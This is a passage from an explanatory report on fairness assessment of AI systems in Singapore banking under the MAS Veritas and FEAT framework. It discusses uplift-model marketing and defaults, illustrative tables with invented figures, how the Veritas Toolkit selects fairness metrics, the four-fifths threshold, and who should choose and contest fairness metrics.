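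The same gap makes it difficult to apply lending metrics to marketing. An equal opportunity test for marketing would check whether the system selects the same share of people from each group among those who would respond because they were contacted, but nobody knows who those people are. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling* extends a 2021 paper that generates a substitute for the missing information, called "surrogate ground truth".

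In *Responsible Uplift Modeling*, Idan and Li (2025) present what they describe as the first method for building fairness into an uplift model during training, and report promising results on real data. The Veritas team therefore had few established tools for this problem in 2020. The consortium's later software includes a demonstration with an uplift model that selects customers for calls about a loan, according to PyPI's *veritastool*.

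### Defaults compared with walk-in customers

Uplift in loans measures how much borrowing a campaign causes, but not whether the borrowers can repay, so the personal-loan study also measured defaults. McCalman reports that the team examined how much the marketing system increased the default rate compared with "walk in" customers, overall and for particular at-risk groups. Walk-in customers come to the bank for a loan without being prompted by the campaign, so their default rate gives an idea of how often borrowers would default without it.

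He does not give the study's results. The table continues the example of groups V and W and adds invented numbers of defaults. It uses the customers the bank did not contact as the walk-in group.

| Per 10,000 customers | Group V | Group W |
|---|---|---|
| Loans without contact | 400 | 450 |
| Defaults without contact | 16 (4%) | 18 (4%) |
| Loans with contact | 600 | 500 |
| Defaults with contact | 36 (6%) | 28 (5.6%) |
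| Extra loans | 200 | 50 |
| Extra defaults | 20 | 10 |

Walk-in customers default at a rate of 4% in both groups. Among contacted customers the rate rises by 2 percentage points in V and 1.6 points in W, so the campaign seems to do slightly less harm in W. But the 50 extra loans in W lead to 10 extra defaults, a rate of 20%, while the rate for the extra loans in V is 10%. The default rate for W conceals this because most of its borrowers would have taken a loan anyway. (The calculation assumes that contact puts nobody off and that people who would have borrowed anyway are no more likely to default after a call.)

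Which group the campaign treats worse depends on the measure. The campaign causes twice as many defaults per customer contacted in V as in W, but a loan that it causes is twice as likely to fail in W. An owner who wrote only that marketing "should not increase defaults unfairly" would still have to choose between these measures, so the owner has to specify whether the fairness objective covers everyone the bank contacts or only those it persuades to borrow.

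Real walk-in customers may also be a poor baseline. People who seek out a loan on their own may need money more urgently than the customers a campaign reaches, or may have planned their borrowing more carefully. Either difference, rather than marketing, could explain a gap in defaults. A bank can avoid this problem by leaving a random group of customers uncontacted, although it gives up some sales. Synthetic data can also avoid it, because its creator can specify what each customer would do with and without a call.

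### Foreign nationals in the marketing study

Jamieson and Lai describe foreign nationals as one of the groups at issue in the study. Banks had historically approved a lower share of loan applications from this group, and a system that learned from those records could disadvantage them further. One remedy they describe is "lifting" the threshold for foreign nationals, which presumably means relaxing it, since a higher cut-off would select fewer people.

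Whether a relaxed threshold helps foreign nationals depends on why banks approved fewer of them. If past lenders turned away people who would have repaid, the new threshold would bring good loans to customers who had missed out. If the lower approval rate reflected a real difference in repayment, the campaign would persuade more people to take loans they couldn't afford, and under the team's principle the marketing system would share responsibility for the defaults. A bank could find out by tracking defaults among the extra customers it reaches, but it would need its own customers' records, because in synthetic data the answer depends on what the designers assumed.

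## Who should choose the fairness metric

Under the Veritas method, the system owner chooses the fairness metric, and that choice can determine how fair the system looks. With the lenient lending policy in the previous section, for example, an owner could report no gap between groups X and Y by choosing equal opportunity, or a gap of 21 percentage points by choosing predictive parity.

McCalman defends letting owners choose the metric. Some of the people who launched Veritas hoped instead for minimum standards or benchmarks shared by all banks, and some researchers recommend particular criteria for lending.

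### The case for the system owner

McCalman argues that an assessment meant for many kinds of system can't prescribe exactly what counts as unjustified disadvantage, because the right measure depends on each system's circumstances.

McCalman also draws on the philosophical idea of an "essentially contested concept". People may share a rough sense of what fairness is but disagree about what is fair in a particular case. In hiring, for example, one employer might use gender quotas to offset past and present discrimination, while another hides applicants' gender from the people making the decision. The two employers would hire different people, and both approaches have thoughtful supporters and critics. He thinks that choosing a fairness metric is the same kind of decision. A regulator that imposed one metric on every system would therefore also impose an ethical position.

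When he wrote in 2021, no jurisdiction required particular metrics in particular circumstances. He concluded that the people responsible for a system had to choose the metrics. They "stake a claim" by stating their fairness objectives and how they will measure them, and then give evidence that the system meets those objectives.

This conclusion is weaker than the argument before it. If people reasonably disagree about fairness, a regulator or a panel of customers could choose the metric as legitimately as a bank. The best reasons for choosing the owner are practical, since the owner knows the product and its customers, has access to the data, and will be accountable for the results.

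### Flattering metrics

One objection is that a bank will choose whichever metric makes its system look good. McCalman replies that an independent assessor can judge whether a system meets its stated objectives, and that other people can comment separately on whether those objectives are fair, if the bank shares parts of the assessment with affected customers, ethics panels, regulators or the public.

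The reply depends heavily on disclosure, which McCalman hoped for but could not ensure. Suppose the owner under the lenient policy chooses equal opportunity as the objective. The assessor can correctly confirm that the system meets it, but a debt charity may never learn of the high default rate in group Y, to which it would have objected.

A regulator can examine a bank's choices without publishing them. On 30 June 2022, MAS released a review of how financial institutions were applying the FEAT principles, according to the regulatory news service DataGuidance. The review examined whether some institutions' policies and governance met the fairness objectives, and how well those policies and governance worked when the institutions used AI. A supervisor with access to several banks can notice when one of them measures fairness in an unusual way. But the FEAT principles are only guidance, so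 a bank that disagreed with MAS could keep its metric.

Banks could also report more than one metric, which would make it harder to pick one just because it flatters the model. The Veritas Toolkit, the consortium's open-source software, computes a table of fairness metrics and highlights one as the primary metric. If a bank disclosed the full table, readers could see any poor results beside the good one. Chhun and colleagues suggest looking at several metrics in turn to understand how a model behaves.

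### Minimum thresholds and industry benchmarks

Hardoon's minimum threshold, Poh's "industry benchmark" and Mohanty's "mathematical way to validate" systems all implied more uniformity than the method eventually provided. A threshold limits how large a gap between groups can be, a benchmark settles how to measure it, and validating a system mathematically would require both.

The main argument for a shared metric is that it makes banks comparable. Suppose three banks each report a gap of three percentage points between men and women. The first compares approval rates, the second compares approval rates among applicants who would repay, and the third compares repayment rates among approved borrowers. Nobody can tell from these figures which bank treats women best. If all three used the same metric, MAS could identify the outlier, and the banks would have less room to choose a metric that makes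 them look fair. A small bank without fairness specialists would also not have to choose from dozens of formulas.

Some evidence suggests that firms want more guidance. France's financial supervisor held workshops with volunteer banks and insurers in 2025, and Chhun and colleagues report that the participants had high expectations that supervisors, and even legislators, would clarify the rules on fairness. These firms were probably among the most advanced, so others may need even more help. But a firm can want clearer rules without wanting the regulator to choose its metric.

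### How the Veritas Toolkit selects a metric

The toolkit offers a compromise between free choice and a fixed benchmark. Accenture and Bank of China developed the first version with support from BNY Mellon, HSBC, Standard Chartered and UOB, according to the MAS release carried by Mondo Visione. Rahmat Lim & Partners explain that version 1.0 covered fairness and version 2.0 added the other three FEAT principles.

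An owner can name a primary fairness metric or let the software select one. Chhun and colleagues note that the Veritas method uses decision trees to select the metric. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer narrows the options. In the toolkit, the owner describes the fairness problem through three settings called concern, priority and impact.

The credit-scoring example that Veritas provides with version 2.0.2 compares applicants by sex and marital status. It sets the concern to "eligible", the priority to "benefit" and the impact to "normal", and lets the software choose the fairness metric.

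The owner of the loan system imagined earlier could give similar answers, because its fairness objective concerns a benefit that eligible applicants might miss. Equal opportunity fits both answers. If the owner were mainly worried about unaffordable debt, the focus would be on preventing a harm instead.

The version 1.0 example from Veritas also uses "eligible" and "benefit", but sets the impact to "significant". The developers entered equal opportunity as the metric themselves, which overrides the automatic choice.

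This approach suits a team that knows its concerns but not the names of the metrics. But the three settings leave out much of what the owner wrote in Part A of the assessment. The owner can't use them to record that losing a loan hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one, or that the worst problem may affect women under 25. The owner also has to tell the software which group is privileged before it can calculate anything.

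The toolkit now has a version for AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework for AI systems in general. AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit* lists AI Verify, MAS Veritas and the AI testing firm Resaro as its developers. This version can convert results from the older toolkit, so a bank doesn't have to repeat its tests. Users can still let the toolkit choose a metric automatically. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* includes the Veritas assessment among the framework's fairness tests.

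AI Verify also has its own decision tree. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Select fairness metrics using fairness tree*, users first select one to three outcomes that would be fair in their case. Guiding questions help them write down their reasons, and after further choices the tool selects one or more metrics. A reviewer can use the written reasons to see why the user took a particular branch and can disagree with that choice.

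### What a threshold of 80 would mean

The version 2.0.2 example sets the fairness threshold to 80. This number probably comes from the four-fifths rule, which US agencies introduced for hiring. Under that rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest rate of any group.

If the rule were applied to loans, a bank that approved 60% of men and 50% of women would pass, because 50 is 83% of 60. The bank would fail if the women's rate fell to 45%, which is 75% of the men's rate.

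The version 1.0 example uses a threshold of 0.43, which looks like a limit on the gap itself. If so, a bank could approve 90% of reliable men and only 48% of reliable women and still pass. The developers were demonstrating the software and may not have meant to recommend either number, but a busy team could easily copy them.

Chhun and colleagues find no robust scientific basis for the 80% rule, which was a practical warning sign. They report broad agreement among researchers that no threshold works in every context. In their example of consumer credit with an average approval rate of about 95%, groups would be very unlikely to differ by more than 20%, so the rule would almost never raise a warning.

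The result can also depend on whether the bank counts benefits or harms. Suppose it approves 95% of men who would repay and 90% of women who would repay. The women's approval rate is about 95% of the men's, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. But these women are twice as likely as the men to be wrongly rejected (10% versus 5%), so the bank would fail by a wide margin if it applied the rule to wrongful rejections.

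*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022) proposes judging a gap with statistical tests instead of rules of thumb such as the four-fifths rule. The tests start from the assumption that a model is fair and check whether the gap in the data is too large for chance to explain.

Hurlin and colleagues tried the tests on a database of retail borrowers, looking for unfairness by gender. The tests rejected the assumption of fairness when a model used gender as an input. Without gender, most models passed on every metric, but some highly non-linear machine learning models still failed. The results also varied strongly with the settings that developers choose before training a model. The researchers could sometimes remove the unfairness by giving all applicants the same value for a single variable, while preserving the model's overall accuracy.

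These tests help detect gaps, but they can't show how large a gap is acceptable. If a bank approved six of ten men and four of ten women, the four-fifths rule would flag a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 applicants of each sex, a test would detect a difference between approval rates of 60% and 58%, but someone would still have to decide whether two percentage points matter. The tests also don't settle which metric to use, because they work with all three families.

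### Criteria recommended for lending

In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann recommended separation, a family of metrics that requires equal error rates across groups. Hurlin and colleagues attribute this choice to the different costs of a lender's mistakes. Rejecting a reliable borrower costs the lender some interest, while approving someone who defaults can cost it most of the loan. Separation accounts for these two errors individually.

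Kozodoi and colleagues also found that lenders could approximately satisfy several fairness criteria at once and reduce unfairness considerably without losing much profit. If a bank can satisfy several criteria closely enough, its choice of primary metric matters less.

A more basic objection is that satisfying a formal criterion may not help anyone. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that such criteria can harm the groups they are meant to protect. In its example of university admissions, one prominent definition would require a university to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications. Equal opportunity could create a similar problem in lending, because a lender could close the gap between men and women by rejecting more of the men who would repay, without helping any women.

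In 2026, Chhun and colleagues declined to recommend one family of metrics for every case. They suggest that a firm ask three questions:

1. Does the law require demographic parity? They conclude that French and European law does not appear to require it for financial uses.
2. Do the groups differ significantly in risk or in other relevant characteristics? If they do, separation or sufficiency is usually more suitable than demographic parity.
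3. Which matters more, making reliable approvals or finding everyone who deserves one? Sufficiency suits a lender that wants to be prudent, and separation suits one that wants to include more creditworthy borrowers.

The second question requires a further judgement about why the groups differ, and two banks with identical data could disagree about it. Sufficiency makes sense if the differences reflect risks that the lender may legitimately consider, but separation may be better if the differences mainly reflect historical bias or structural inequality.

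Separation also has a drawback that the 2021 recommendation doesn't remove. When groups differ in risk, a lender generally needs a different cut-off for each group to achieve separation. Two applicants with the same risk could then receive different decisions because one is a man and the other a woman. A bank in Singapore that did this would be using a personal attribute in its decisions and would need to justify the practice under F2.

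The newer work therefore supports McCalman's view that choosing a fairness metric involves ethical judgement, but it leaves the owner fewer options than he suggests. For a loan model whose applicant groups differ substantially in risk, Chhun and colleagues narrow the sensible options to two families of metrics and identify the judgement needed to choose between them.

### Whether context rules out a standard

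McCalman argues convincingly against a single metric for every AI system in finance, but the argument is less convincing for two banks that offer the same kind of unsecured loan to similar customers in Singapore. Their applicants and data may differ, but the main harms are the same, so the banks could report at least one metric in common.

MAS or the consortium could set a default metric for each common product and let system owners depart from it if they explain why. This would make ordinary cases comparable and preserve the owner's judgement in unusual ones. The toolkit already lets an owner override its automatic choice, so the software would need little change. A common threshold would be harder to justify because the meaning of a gap between groups depends so much on approval rates and sample sizes.

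### Value judgements inside defaults

A default list of metrics can make an ethical choice look like a technical one. AI Verify Foundation lists eight fairness metrics for its tests, all of which compare predictions with actual outcomes. The list omits demographic parity, which compares only the decisions. One of the main reasons to look at approval rates is that repayment records may themselves be the product of past discrimination, and a team that relied on this list might never consider that possibility.

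Leaving the choice to each owner still requires such judgements, and it can make them harder to find. Anyone can inspect the toolkit's open-source code and object to how it selects a metric, but an owner's reasons may be available only to the bank and its assessor.

### Who can contest the choice

Chhun and colleagues argue that banks should not leave fairness to data scientists. They suggest that the board approve a written policy and receive regular reports, while business and technical teams apply the policy to particular systems. This would give the choice of metric more authority within the bank, but customers would still have no part in it.

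In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people without expertise in AI to make these decisions while assessing a credit-rating model. The model used a well-known German data set that covers 1,000 people and records 20 characteristics for each. The researchers counted only age and gender as legally protected. In individual sessions, each participant chose which characteristics mattered for fairness, matched them with metrics and set the largest acceptable gap, thinking aloud throughout.

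The participants considered many characteristics beyond the legally protected ones. They chose different metrics for different characteristics, whereas experts often apply the same metric to all. Some participants wanted to design their own metrics. The participants' thresholds varied but were stricter than those experts typically use. Luo and colleagues cite two common standards, the 80% rule and a maximum difference of ten percentage points.

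The study had only 30 participants and no real loans at stake, so a Singaporean bank can't learn from it what its own customers would accept. But it weakens the argument that the subject is too technical for customers. It also gives banks a reason to be cautious about choosing a threshold on their own, since the people affected may want a stricter one. Because the participants disagreed, consulting customers would not by itself produce an industry benchmark.

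The Australian government's *Fairness* advises people planning to use AI to consult experts and affected parties when they define fairness, and to document how they balanced competing priorities. In the Veritas sequence that Li sets out, only internal stakeholders give feedback before external reporting. A bank that wanted its customers to influence the choice would have to consult them earlier, while the owner is still writing the fairness objective.
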